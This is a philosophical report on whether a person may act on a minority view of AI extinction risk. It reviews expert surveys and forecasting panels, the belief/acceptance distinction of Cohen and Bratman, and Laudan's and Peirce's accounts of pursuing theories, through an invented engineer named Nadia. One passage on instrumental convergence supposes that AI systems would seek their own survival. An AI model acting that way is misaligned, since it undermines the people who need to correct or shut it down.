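# Acting on a minority view of AI risk: belief, acceptance and pursuit-worthiness

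## What is a minority view about AI risk, and what does acting on one involve?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do serious harm. This report is about its most extreme form, in which advanced AI systems cause human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely this is, with views ranging from close to impossible to close to certain. People still have to decide what to do, and a few change careers, campaign in public or press for laws on the basis of a claim about the danger that they do not fully believe and that most relevant experts reject.

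People who act on a minority view of AI risk could appeal to two distinctions that philosophers have drawn. L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman separated believing a claim from accepting it, which means choosing to use it as a premise for some purpose. Larry Laudan separated accepting a theory from pursuing it, which means working on it without taking a stand on its truth. Either distinction might justify what these people do, or it might just give them a respectable way to describe what they had already decided to do.

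### Credence, belief and disagreement

A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true. To believe a claim is to take it to be true. Philosophers disagree about how the two relate, but someone who gives a claim a credence of 0.15 thinks it is probably false, and so does not believe it. Belief normally follows the evidence, and people do not choose it. Nobody can come to believe that it is raining because a friend offers them ten pounds, though they can carry an umbrella for the money.

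A low credence can still give someone a reason to act. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives an example: if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of everyone alive. Nobody has to believe that extinction is coming for the product to be large. (The product does depend on the 0.1%, which nobody has measured.)

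Conciliationism is the view that you should move your credence towards that of equally competent people who disagree with you. If your credence is 0.4 and a colleague with the same evidence and skill arrives at 0.05, a conciliationist holds that you should lower yours, since you have no independent reason to think your colleague made the mistake. Some philosophers reject this and hold that whoever in fact reasoned correctly may keep their credence.

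A person's estimate based on the arguments alone is the one she would give if she did not know what anyone else had concluded. Her estimate after weighing other people's judgment is often different, and from here on "credence" means this second estimate.

Conciliationism does not specify who counts as equally competent. This matters a great deal for AI risk, because the opinions one hears depend heavily on whom one asks.

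### What the experts think

A minority view is one that most members of a named group of relevant experts reject. Naming the group is essential.

The best-known figures for machine-learning researchers come from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the answers of 1,321 respondents who gave a probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other main source is the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels. Rose Hadshar described its 2022 tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) debated and revised their forecasts. In a smaller exercise, the institute chose 22 people because they disagreed about AI and had them look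 for the source of the disagreement. Its newest panel results, from May and June 2026, are in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Who answered | Outcome in question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Kauk |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Hadshar |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Hadshar |
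| "Concerned" experts in the exercise with 22 people | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| "Skeptical" forecasters in the same exercise | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |

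These rows measure different things. The 2026 panel in the last row estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, not of extinction. Extinction would require far more deaths, so the median expert's figure for it can hardly be above 2% in the slow world or 10% in the rapid one, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

The median also doesn't show how widely answers varied. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. At least half the researchers gave 5% or less, but the high answers made the mean three times the median. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and found that the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Anyone who asks chatbots about the risk will therefore see much less disagreement than there is among researchers.

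Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a complaint that the survey behind the 5% figure is worded in a way that invites answers about extinction. It also reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the complaint fairly well. The survey used four different wordings of the question, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

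That reply does not address a deeper objection. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking for a probability at all treats researchers as if they had privileged foresight and conceals how unsure they are. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, well behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%), and only 9% thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. The response rate was 7.6%, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the contrast with the 2023 survey is striking. The two results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation. But they do suggest that many researchers give the 5% figure because they are asked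 for one, and do not live by it.

Other recent findings are less alarming than they sound. Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round study with 272 experts in late 2025. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. But on the scale MIT FutureTech published for the study, an outcome counts as catastrophic at one million deaths or more, or about one person in eight thousand. That would be terrible, but very far from extinction. Many experts are also optimistic about AI overall. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive.

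### The same view in two rooms

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) grouped 111 respondents by occupation and had them rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Only 27% of respondents agreed. Academics averaged 2.40 and industry staff 2.29, while safety researchers averaged 3.57. Academics (3.27) and industry staff (3.57) leaned towards agreeing that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while safety researchers (1.57) firmly disagreed.

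So a minority view among machine-learning researchers can be common inside a safety team. The two groups almost certainly differ in their views, but the size of the difference is uncertain because Field's sample contained only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship.

It is much less clear how a conciliationist should respond. People who already fear AI are the ones who go into safety research, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. But 63% of Field's respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. This is one of the basic arguments for worry, and the least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Each camp therefore has a plausible reason to deny that the other is equally competent.

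Minority views also lie at both ends of the range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collects estimates from well-known figures, lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI danger, at over 95% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, at under 0.01%. Most AI researchers reject both views. At least half of those in the 2023 survey gave an estimate at least 500 times LeCun's. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

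An engineer who suspects but doesn't quite believe that LeCun is right could build a career on speeding up AI, campaign against safety rules and lobby to repeal them. Any principle that permits acting on the alarmed view at low credence must also permit this, unless someone can show a relevant difference between the two cases.

### Nadia and claim M

The rest of the discussion uses one invented case. Nadia is a software engineer. She has read the arguments about AI risk and has taken account of the fact that most researchers are less worried than the authors she finds persuasive. She ends up with a credence of 0.15 in this claim:

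**M:** unless frontier AI training is halted by an enforced agreement, AI will cause human extinction.

"Frontier" means the most capable systems of the day. M is about what happens if no such agreement is reached, so reaching one would not by itself make M true. Nadia does not believe M. She thinks it is more than five times as likely to be false as true. Even so, she is considering leaving her job for a career in AI safety, running a public campaign for a halt, and pushing for a law that would make the halt binding.

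Some real people are in positions like Nadia's. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman, on receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. His stated reasons were that he was very worried about AI and saw little future in the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Gowers's own position is closer to Nadia's. He did not share Tsimerman's level of concern, but he joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were high.

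The published position nearest to M is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which holds that avoiding extinction would require halting the race through coordination among all relevant companies and governments. No survey in the table put M itself to anyone, but the 2023 answers set a limit on how many researchers could believe it. Suppose a respondent gives probability *s* to extinction or disempowerment from AI, probability *h* to an enforced halt, and credence *c* to extinction if there is no halt. The route to extinction through "no halt" is only one of the ways the bad outcome could come about, so *s* must be at least (1 − *h*) × *c*, and therefore

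*c* ≤ *s* / (1 − *h*).

For the median researcher, *s* is 0.05. If she thinks a halt is 50% likely, her credence in M is at most 0.10. For her credence to exceed 0.5, she would have to think a halt more than 90% likely, which would have been a strange forecast in 2023. Most machine-learning researchers in that survey therefore rejected M, and the forecasting panels gave similar results.

More surprisingly, some of the most prominent people worried about AI risk probably reject M too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yoshua Bengio at 20%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10–25% and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%. By the same calculation, Bengio, Hinton and Amodei could believe M only if they thought a halt more likely than not. Christiano could believe M even if he thought a halt had only a 10% chance, so his figure doesn't settle whether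 he does. M is a majority view only in much smaller groups, such as those formed to demand a halt.

Nadia's own estimate of 0.15, by contrast, is unremarkable. It is well above the median researcher's and a little below the mean. She is unusual in that she might organise her life around a claim she thinks is false.

Opinion may well have changed since these surveys. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as now seeing "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that an Anthropic safety researcher gives that figure for the next ten years. Each statement is one person's view, and neither amounts to M.

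People can support the slowdown Nadia wants without thinking M is true or even likely. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In a poll covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Nadia could campaign on the ground that a 15% chance of extinction is far too high. She needs a philosophical distinction only if she wants to use M itself as a premise when she reasons, speaks or legislates.

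A distinction can justify someone in acting on a minority view only if it supplies a reason that her credence and the expected values do not already give her. The reason must also fit the act, since what entitles someone to spend her own working life on a claim may not entitle her to bind other people by law. And the distinction must specify circumstances in which she should stop.

Rationalization is giving reasons for a choice that was made on other grounds and would not change if those reasons failed. Suppose Nadia is bored at work, most of her friends are in AI safety, and she has already drafted her resignation letter when she comes across Cohen and Bratman. She starts telling people that she accepts M without believing it, which may be true. But if her credence in M fell to 0.01 and she carried on as before, giving the same explanation, then that explanation was never her reason for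 acting. People who do nothing can rationalize too. Gowers admits that he put off thinking about extinction risk partly because he feared the moral responsibilities he might find, and for a while a sceptical argument would have given him as good a rationalization as acceptance gives Nadia.

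## How does accepting a claim differ from believing it?

When Nadia says she accepts M without believing it, she is using a distinction that L. Jonathan Cohen drew in a 1989 article and developed in his 1992 book *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*. Laura Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* illustrates it with a defence lawyer who believes, on the evidence, that her client is guilty. She takes his innocence as a premise while trying the case, because her profession requires it, but not when she is at brunch with her friends.

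Other people can learn something from Nadia's remark only if acceptance is a real attitude, and not just a polite word for acting on a hunch. If it is real, her remark describes something she either does or fails to do, and they could in principle check which.

### Cohen's two attitudes

Cohen defines believing a claim as being disposed to feel that it is true, and that its denial is false, whenever one thinks about the matter. People keep their beliefs even when they don't have this feeling, such as when they are asleep. To accept a claim is "to have or adopt a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it, which means using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think, whether or not it feels true.

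William Alston adopts the distinction in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* and describes it in terms of tendencies. Someone who believes a claim tends to affirm it when asked, feel that it is so, believe what she thinks follows from it, reason from it, act on it, and be surprised if it turns out false. Alston says that someone who accepts the claim has much the same tendencies, apart from the feeling. Including surprise seems wrong, since a lawyer who accepts her client's innocence without believing in it would not be surprised by a confession. Cohen identified belief with the feeling alone, whereas Alston thinks readiness to reason from a claim is also part of believing it.

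Acceptance, unlike belief, is voluntary, though within limits. Alston imagines the captain of the defence in an American football game, who has to guess the other side's next play. The captain thinks a run up the middle is most likely, though he isn't sure, and he accepts that it will happen so that he can position his players. But he could not accept that the quarterback will turn round and run the wrong way.

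Belief also comes in degrees, from an inkling to complete certainty, but on Cohen's account acceptance does not. Nadia either uses M as a premise or doesn't, so she cannot accept it to degree 0.15. She could reason from the premise that M has a 15% chance of being true, but she already believes that, so this would not be a case of acceptance without belief.

Belief and acceptance also differ under deduction. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.95 in each of twenty independent claims. She may well feel that each one is true, but her credence that all twenty are true should be 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so she should not believe the conjunction, even though it follows from the twenty claims. If she accepts all twenty as premises, however, she must accept the conjunction too or withdraw one of the twenty. Cohen therefore held that acceptance is closed under deduction and belief is not, though he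 added that accepting some premises commits a person only to the consequences she recognises.

This makes acceptance more demanding than it sounds. If Nadia accepts M and also accepts that governments will never enforce a halt, she must accept that AI will cause human extinction and plan on it wherever she uses both premises. Having a credence of 0.15 in M doesn't commit her to this.

Finally, only evidence can justify believing a claim, while practical and moral reasons can also justify accepting it. The lawyer's professional duty is not evidence that her client is innocent, so it can't justify believing that he is, but it is a good reason to accept that he is. Soter treats the decision to accept a claim as a trade-off between what one's evidence supports and how one wants to act, and holds that neither settles it alone. So even if Nadia only accepts the claim, she can still be criticized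 for ignoring the evidence.

The football captain goes beyond his evidence by treating the most likely play as if it were certain, while the lawyer goes against hers. Nadia thinks M is probably false, so if she accepted it she would, like the lawyer, be going against her evidence. Soter notes that Renée Jorgensen uses a notion of acceptance on which nobody can accept a claim while thinking it false, and in that sense Nadia cannot accept M. On Soter's own account she can, but the account leaves open whether it would be rational.

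### Bratman and the bounded context

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical reasoning draws on more than beliefs. It can be reasonable to take something for granted in one context but not in another where it is just as relevant. Belief does not vary with context in this way. As Soter remarks, it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays that Mercury is the planet closest to the sun, and not to believe it on Thursdays.

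Bratman (1999), in the reprint of *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context*, bases the argument on a theory of planning. People have limited mental resources and need to coordinate with others and with themselves over time, so they make partial plans and fill in the details as they go. They then have to work out how to carry out each plan and rule out options that don't fit with it. Someone who reasons this way has to take some things for granted, and Bratman argues that what she takes for granted need not match her beliefs.

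One of his examples is a construction project. The planner has to decide now whether to build everything at once or in two stages, but each sub-contractor can give only a range of likely costs. To be safe, the planner takes it for granted that every bill will come in at the top of its range, and checks whether there would be enough money. If somebody offered a bet on the actual total, the planner would reason from a different figure. The evidence is the same in both cases, but running out of money halfway through a building is far worse than having some left over, while in the bet guessing too high is no worse than guessing too low.

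Bratman identified five practical pressures that can make it reasonable to accept a claim. One is that some errors are worse than others. Fabio Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, lists the other four: the need to simplify one's reasoning, the needs of social cooperation, special relationships with particular people, and the preconditions of any practical reasoning. Bratman conceded that simplification doesn't by itself prove that acceptance and belief are distinct.

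The example of a special relation is a close friend accused of a terrible crime on strong evidence. Loyalty may still make it reasonable to take his innocence for granted when planning a dinner party, though it would be no reason to do so on the jury. To illustrate the preconditions of reasoning, Bratman describes a soldier who writes in a morning letter that he doubts he will survive the day. The soldier then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be alive to carry it out, since he could hardly plan the day otherwise.

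Bratman denies that acceptance is mere supposition or mere pretence, and Soter's comparison of these attitudes helps to explain why. You can suppose that a herd of angry elephants is outside your flat and work out what would follow without getting up from your chair, whereas the construction planner acts on the accepted claim by splitting the project. Pretence involves action, but it can leave your private reasoning unchanged. A host who invites the accused friend to dinner but quietly locks up the silver is pretending. If he had accepted his friend's innocence for the evening, he would have left the silver where it was.

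Cohen and Bratman disagree about how far acceptance extends. Cohen holds that people accept whatever they use as a premise, whether or not they also believe it. On Soter's reading, Bratman treats beliefs as the default background to reasoning and acceptance as an adjustment to that background, so acceptance needs special explanation only when it differs from belief. Cohen's 1989 definition also allows a person to adopt a premise "in some or all contexts", so someone could accept a claim everywhere and permanently. Bratman's examples are all much narrower, and the longest lasts for one building project.

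### What an accepter has to do

Soter follows Bratman and asks what goes on in the mind of someone who accepts a claim she doesn't believe. On Soter's Gating View, beliefs shape reasoning and action automatically. To reason from something else, a person has to notice when a belief is about to have its usual effect, block that effect, and redirect her thinking.

Accepting a claim is harder the more often a conflicting belief comes up. It is fairly easy to accept that an unpunctual friend will be on time for lunch, which means arriving early, making no backup plans and not dwelling on the last few lunches. It is much harder for a parent who believes that his child is lying about something serious to accept what she says in general, because the belief will affect what he notices, what he asks and what he lets her do, and he has to catch it each time.

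People can set a belief aside when they reason. If you believe that Joe stole the money, you can still treat the theft as unsolved, or even treat Amy as the thief. You can also set aside a doubt. Nadia would need to do this, because she has to keep her view that M is probably false out of her reasoning.

On this account, acceptance is a series of efforts over time rather than a single decision that takes effect at once, and a tired or distracted person may slip back into relying on what she believes. This qualifies Cohen's all-or-nothing contrast, because people can be better or worse at sticking to a premise even though the premise itself is either accepted or not.

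Soter cites research on emotion regulation as evidence that minds can do this. Psychologists distinguish strategies that stop an emotion from arising, such as avoiding a situation or reinterpreting it, from strategies that control its effects once it has arisen. An especially well-studied strategy of the second kind is expressive suppression, such as keeping a straight face at something disgusting or stifling a yelp during a frightening film. Suppression doesn't directly change the emotion, takes effort, and interferes with other mentally demanding tasks. Soter proposes that acceptance applies the same mechanisms to beliefs.

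This is evidence by analogy, because studies of people who hide their disgust don't measure whether anyone can reason for long from a premise she thinks false. Soter acknowledges that researchers have paid less attention to how people suppress an emotion's effects on thought. Still, the research makes it plausible that people can suppress a belief's effects for a while, which is all the lawyer has to do.

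The findings on long-term suppression are less encouraging. Studies that Soter cites link suppression in daily life to negative mood, poorer cognitive performance and stress-related symptoms, and researchers generally think it a worse strategy than reinterpreting the situation. The evidence is mostly correlational, and nobody has shown that it applies to belief. Still, Soter reasonably concludes that a person who means to accept something for years and in every part of her life might find it easier to try to believe it. Such a person may end up believing it anyway, since what she accepts will affect which evidence she comes across.

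### Can beliefs and goals do the same work?

Paglieri thinks that Bratman's examples can be explained without an extra attitude. The construction planner believes that costs at the top of the range are unlikely but possible and would bring serious financial trouble, which he wants to avoid. That is enough to explain his caution. The accused man's friend can have the same view of the man's guilt at dinner and on the jury, but he wants to be loyal at dinner and to reach a true verdict on the jury. The soldier thinks that giving in to despair would stop him from doing his duty. Paglieri adds that it is more natural to say that the planner doesn't want to risk high costs than that he accepts that costs will be high. Thompson, in *Believe It or Not*, gives a more general reason not to add attitudes: the arguments for adding one new belief-like state to psychology are equally good arguments for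 adding many.

Paglieri's explanation shows why it makes sense to split the project, but not how the planner reached that decision, which can make a difference. Suppose that three sub-contractors each quote between £20,000 and £30,000, the planner has £80,000, and splitting the project costs an extra £3,000. A planner who takes the top of each range for granted gets a total of £90,000 and splits the project. Someone who reasons with probabilities might instead treat every figure in each range as equally likely and the three bills as independent, which gives a one in six chance of going over budget. If going over budget would cost her £30,000, the average loss is £5,000, so she also splits the project. If it would cost only £12,000, the average loss is £2,000, so she builds everything at once. The planner who took the top figures for granted splits the project in both cases.

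In *Belief*, Brian Weatherson (2024) compares Sully and Mack, two fans of the Boston Red Sox, who won baseball's World Series in 2004. Each is offered a free choice between a bet that pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year and one that pays $60 if the team that won in 2004 wins this year. Sully takes the 2004 result as given, sees that he can't do worse with the second bet, and picks it. Mack wonders whether the Red Sox won in 2005 instead, decides that 2004 is very likely, and picks the same bet. Weatherson insists that these are different psychological processes and that neither approximates the other.

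Paglieri's explanation fits Mack much better than Sully. But Sully believes what he takes as given, and the construction planner does not. The word "acceptance" does still seem to describe something, though this example makes it look more like a way of reasoning than a new kind of mental state.

Paglieri also keeps the notion of acceptance. For him, someone who accepts a claim is disposed to act on it if certain conditions hold, while someone who believes it is ready to act on it no matter what. The planner, for example, is disposed to budget for the worst when there is a danger of bankruptcy. Engel (1998) also takes a middle position, on which acceptance is distinct from belief but rests on it and is a species of it. Paglieri's account could work for Nadia if she can say what her condition is. If she is ready to act on M whatever the circumstances, Paglieri would say that she believes it.

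### Does belief itself shift with the stakes?

Bratman's argument depends on belief staying the same across contexts, and Weatherson denies that it does. In his view, to believe something is roughly to be willing to use it as a starting point in deliberation, and what people are willing to start from depends on the question they are considering. He predicts the effects of a proposed minimum price for alcohol with the simple supply-and-demand graphs of introductory economics, but he doesn't use them when he thinks about the minimum wage. Some philosophers would say that he only ever accepts the simple model. Weatherson says that he believes it while he is thinking about the questions it suits, and that many so-called acceptances are really beliefs that change easily with a person's interests. Clarke, in *Assertion, Belief, and Context*, similarly argues from the link between belief and sincere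 assertion that whether someone believes a claim depends on which alternatives she is considering.

Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder object that a fully rational person does not change her beliefs when nothing bearing on their truth has changed. Their example is Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. She will refuse a bet that pays a penny if she is right and kills her if she is wrong, but it seems absurd to say that she has stopped believing that steel is stronger. Ross and Schroeder conclude that belief is a default disposition to treat a claim as true, which high stakes can override. Weatherson replies that this makes Stella incoherent, because she would believe that the bet will win her a penny and do her no harm, want the penny, and still refuse the bet.

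Even if Weatherson is right that high stakes can take away a belief Stella had, his account does not fit the lawyer, who never believed that her client was innocent. On his test, a person believes a claim only if assuming it would make no difference to how she answers the questions that currently interest her. Suppose the lawyer wonders during the trial how likely it is that her client did it. Her honest answer is "very likely", but if she assumes he is innocent, the answer becomes "no chance". She therefore fails the test for believing that he is innocent, yet she carries on planning her next cross-examination from that premise.

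By Weatherson's test, Nadia doesn't believe M, because whenever she asks herself how likely it is, she answers 0.15. His objection reduces the number of cases that count as acceptance without belief, perhaps by a lot, but hers is still one of them.

### Accepting M for one task

Suppose Nadia joins a group drafting the rules for an enforced halt, and has a week to write the part on inspecting data centres. Accepting M for that week would change how she works in ways a colleague could see. If somebody proposes letting one company continue frontier training under supervision, she rejects it because, given M, continued training ends in extinction. When it occurs to her that the exemption is tolerable because there is an 85% chance that M is false, she sets the thought aside and goes back to the draft. Outside the task she goes by her credence, for instance when a friend offers her a bet on M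 or when she decides whether to take out a mortgage.

She also has the kind of reasons Bratman described. Her colleagues need a common premise so that their parts of the draft fit together, and designing rules for one situation is much simpler than designing them for several. When drafting a plan to build data centres faster, the engineer who half-suspects that LeCun is right could accept, for the same reasons, that AI poses no danger.

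But Nadia can't rely on her acceptance of M for the task when deciding whether to take the task on. Whether to spend a week on these rules depends partly on how likely it is that anyone will need them, and using M as a premise would assume the answer. She has to make that decision with her credence of 0.15.

A career is mostly made up of decisions like that one. Over thirty years Nadia will have to choose between jobs, decide which projects to drop, judge other people's arguments about the risk, and ask herself from time to time whether to leave the field. In many of these decisions the probability of M is part of the question. A safety researcher who has to assess new evidence that AI is less dangerous than she feared can't do it properly while treating M as settled. The effort would be a problem too. Nadia would be in the position of Soter's parent, with a doubt to hold back at work, at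 home and every time a good sceptical paper came out. (Soter suggests that a scientist who backs an unlikely hypothesis may need only something weaker, which Will Fleisher calls endorsement.)

Cohen's definition allows her to accept M in all contexts. But if she also thinks that governments will never enforce a halt, and uses that as a premise too, she has to plan her savings, and whether to have children, around human extinction. Few people would do this for a claim they think is probably false, and her reasons for accepting M while drafting inspection rules are not reasons to plan her life around it. She can still accept M for one task after another, and go back to her credence each time she decides what to do next. But then she needs a reason other than acceptance to stay in the career.

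## When is a theory worth pursuing before it is worth accepting?

Nadia needs a reason to stay in her career that doesn't require her to treat M as true for thirty years. Scientists often have such a reason. They spend years on theories they don't believe, and their colleagues rarely find it odd. The nineteenth-century chemist Edward Frankland could not accept the atomic theory as true and did not want to be taken for a "blind believer", but he kept using it "as a useful ladder".

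Laudan's 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems* distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it. To accept a theory, in his sense, is to treat it as if it were true. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer 2025) takes a fuller description of pursuit from Peter Achinstein, in which pursuing a theory includes making it precise, relating it to other theories, applying it to new areas, and drawing out and testing its consequences.

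Pursuing a theory doesn't require taking a stand on whether it is true, so one can rationally pursue theories that one couldn't rationally believe. Cabrera points out in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* that a scientist can rationally pursue ten rival hypotheses in order to eliminate nine of them, though she could not rationally believe all ten. She can also pursue a theory that is still too vague for anyone to believe. Cabrera thinks that pursuing a theory involves accepting it in something like Bratman's sense, as a presupposition for the sake of further inquiry. That fits a physicist working out the consequences of string theory, but it fits much less well when she is testing a theory, because she can't presuppose the answer. So Nadia could pursue M without believing or accepting it.

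### Laudan's rule

Laudan was mainly interested in research traditions, which are families of theories that share assumptions about what the world contains and how to study it. He held that scientists should accept the tradition with the greatest total success in solving problems, but that it is rational to pursue a tradition that is making progress faster than any of its rivals. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) states and criticises this test for pursuit.

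Suppose an old research tradition has solved 200 problems and now solves one a year, while a new one has solved only eight, all in the past two years. If the problems matter equally, a scientist who follows Laudan accepts the old tradition and pursues the new one. *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* (Lichtenstein, 2021) notes that a tradition can also be acceptable on this account without being worth pursuing, for instance if it has stopped producing anything new.

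Galileo is one of Laudan's examples. At first, Galileo's physics explained far less than Aristotle's and raised more conceptual difficulties. But Galileo was quickly explaining things that embarrassed the Aristotelians, such as the phases of Venus, the moons of Jupiter and the equal speed at which heavy and light bodies fall. Laudan thought this made it rational to work on Galileo's ideas before it was rational to accept them.

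The rule depends on counting problems, and nobody has a good way to do that. In *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981), his reply to critics, Laudan says that a theory solves a problem if, together with the starting conditions, it entails a description of whatever needed explaining. The theory doesn't have to be true or probable. But he concedes that his approach still needs clear criteria for telling one problem from another and for weighing their importance. Without these, a scientist who likes a theory can raise its count by treating one solved problem as several.

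A more basic objection is that Laudan's rule measures what a line of work has yielded recently, while a scientist deciding what to work on wants to know what it will yield. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, credits this point to Laurie Anne Whitt, who argued that a new tradition may have achieved very little and still have excellent prospects, for example because it has conceptual resources that nobody has used.

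Recent progress also depends on how many people are trying. Duerr and Fischer give the example of general relativity, which flourished for about a decade after 1915, stagnated until the mid-1950s and then revived. If a theory needed recent progress to be worth pursuing, physicists in 1940 should have left general relativity alone. But it had stagnated because most physicists were working on more fashionable topics, not because there was nothing left to discover. In the 1880s the chemist J. H. van 't Hoff used a test much like Laudan's to judge the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules. He compared the theory to an investment that barely earned the 4% interest then current and concluded that it was not worth pursuing, but it is now a standard part of physics courses.

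Fast progress is decent evidence that a line of research is worth pursuing, but slow progress is weak evidence against pursuing it, particularly when few people have tried.

### The economy of research

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had approached the question differently decades earlier. Researchers can think of far more hypotheses than they can test, and each test uses money, time and energy that could go to another. Peirce concluded that they should choose the tests that add most to knowledge for a given amount of these resources. He called this the economy of research.

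A hypothesis can do well by this standard because it is improbable. Peirce thought researchers should take up a hypothesis early if they could refute it quickly, since they could then move on to others. But he would not have pursued every improbable claim. He would have told a man who claimed he could turn lead into gold that he had no time to make gold. He also expected returns to diminish, so a hypothesis worth a month's work might not be worth a second year's.

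Nyrup turns Peirce's idea into a family of decision models. In a simple version, a researcher has no settled view of a hypothesis and gives it probability *p*. If it is true, her tests have a chance *a* of showing this. If it is false, they have a chance *b* of showing that. Assume that the tests never mislead her, though they may leave the matter open, and that reaching the right answer is worth 10 units either way. The expected gain is then

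10 × [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*].

A test might be good at exposing false hypotheses but poor at establishing true ones, with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.9. Under that test, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.15 has an expected gain of 7.95, while one with a probability of 0.6 has an expected gain of only 4.8. If the values of *a* and *b* are swapped, the gains are 3.05 and 6.2, and the more probable hypothesis is the better one to pursue. The choice therefore depends on both the probability of each hypothesis and what the available tests can reveal.

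Duerr and Fischer develop the same idea into a general cost-benefit account. The benefits of pursuing a theory are mainly intellectual, such as explanatory power, unification of separate phenomena and accurate prediction. The researcher discounts these benefits by how likely she is to get them. The costs include the difficulty of the work and the benefits she gives up by not working on something else. Duerr and Fischer don't think anyone can calculate the balance exactly. They rely on the judgement of evaluators who know the science and have no personal interest in the outcome, and they expect them to disagree sometimes.

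Their account has an absolute version and a comparative one. A theory is worth pursuing in the absolute sense if its expected gains are good relative to the resources it requires. It is worth pursuing in preference to another theory only if its gains are better relative to its resources than the other's. Plenty of research passes only the first test, and people who defend a favourite project often argue only that it passes that one. A convincing argument that AI misalignment deserves study doesn't show that it deserves Nadia's time more than, for example, AI-generated misinformation does.

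A funder also has to consider which projects it can fund together. Suppose a research centre has £1 million, and project A would cost all of it. Project B is as good as A, project C is nearly as good, and each would cost £500,000. The centre should probably fund B and C, even though A is better than C.

### Who is pursuing what, and why

Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, offer a scheme that makes these judgements easier to compare. It is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if pursuing X serves the set of goals Z. They add that Z must be Y's own goals. If Nadia doesn't care about advancing physics, the fact that string theory would advance physics gives her no reason to work on it.

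Theories and technologies need different tests of whether they are worth pursuing. A theory should have the potential to explain something. A technology should be useful, manageable and not too dangerous, but it need not explain anything. Šešelja and colleagues use the example of nuclear weapons. Building them was part of how physicists pursued nuclear physics, and it produced evidence for the theory. But someone can think the physics is well worth pursuing and the weapons are not, as long as there are other ways to get the evidence. In AI safety, the theory might be an account of why models acquire aims that nobody intended, and the technology might be a method for detecting such aims.

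Y can be one person or a whole field. When Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in the 1910s, some earth scientists thought it unworthy even of investigation. A historian might ask whether Wegener had good reasons to spend his own time on it, which depends partly on his skills and interests. She might also ask whether geology as a whole would have gained from somebody's working on it. A geologist could answer yes to the second question and carry on with her own research. It follows that scientists don't have to disagree in order to work on different theories, since they can agree that several are worth pursuing and divide them up. (Fleisher's inquisitive reasons, which are reasons to work on a theory because the work helps inquiry, include benefits of this kind to the field.)

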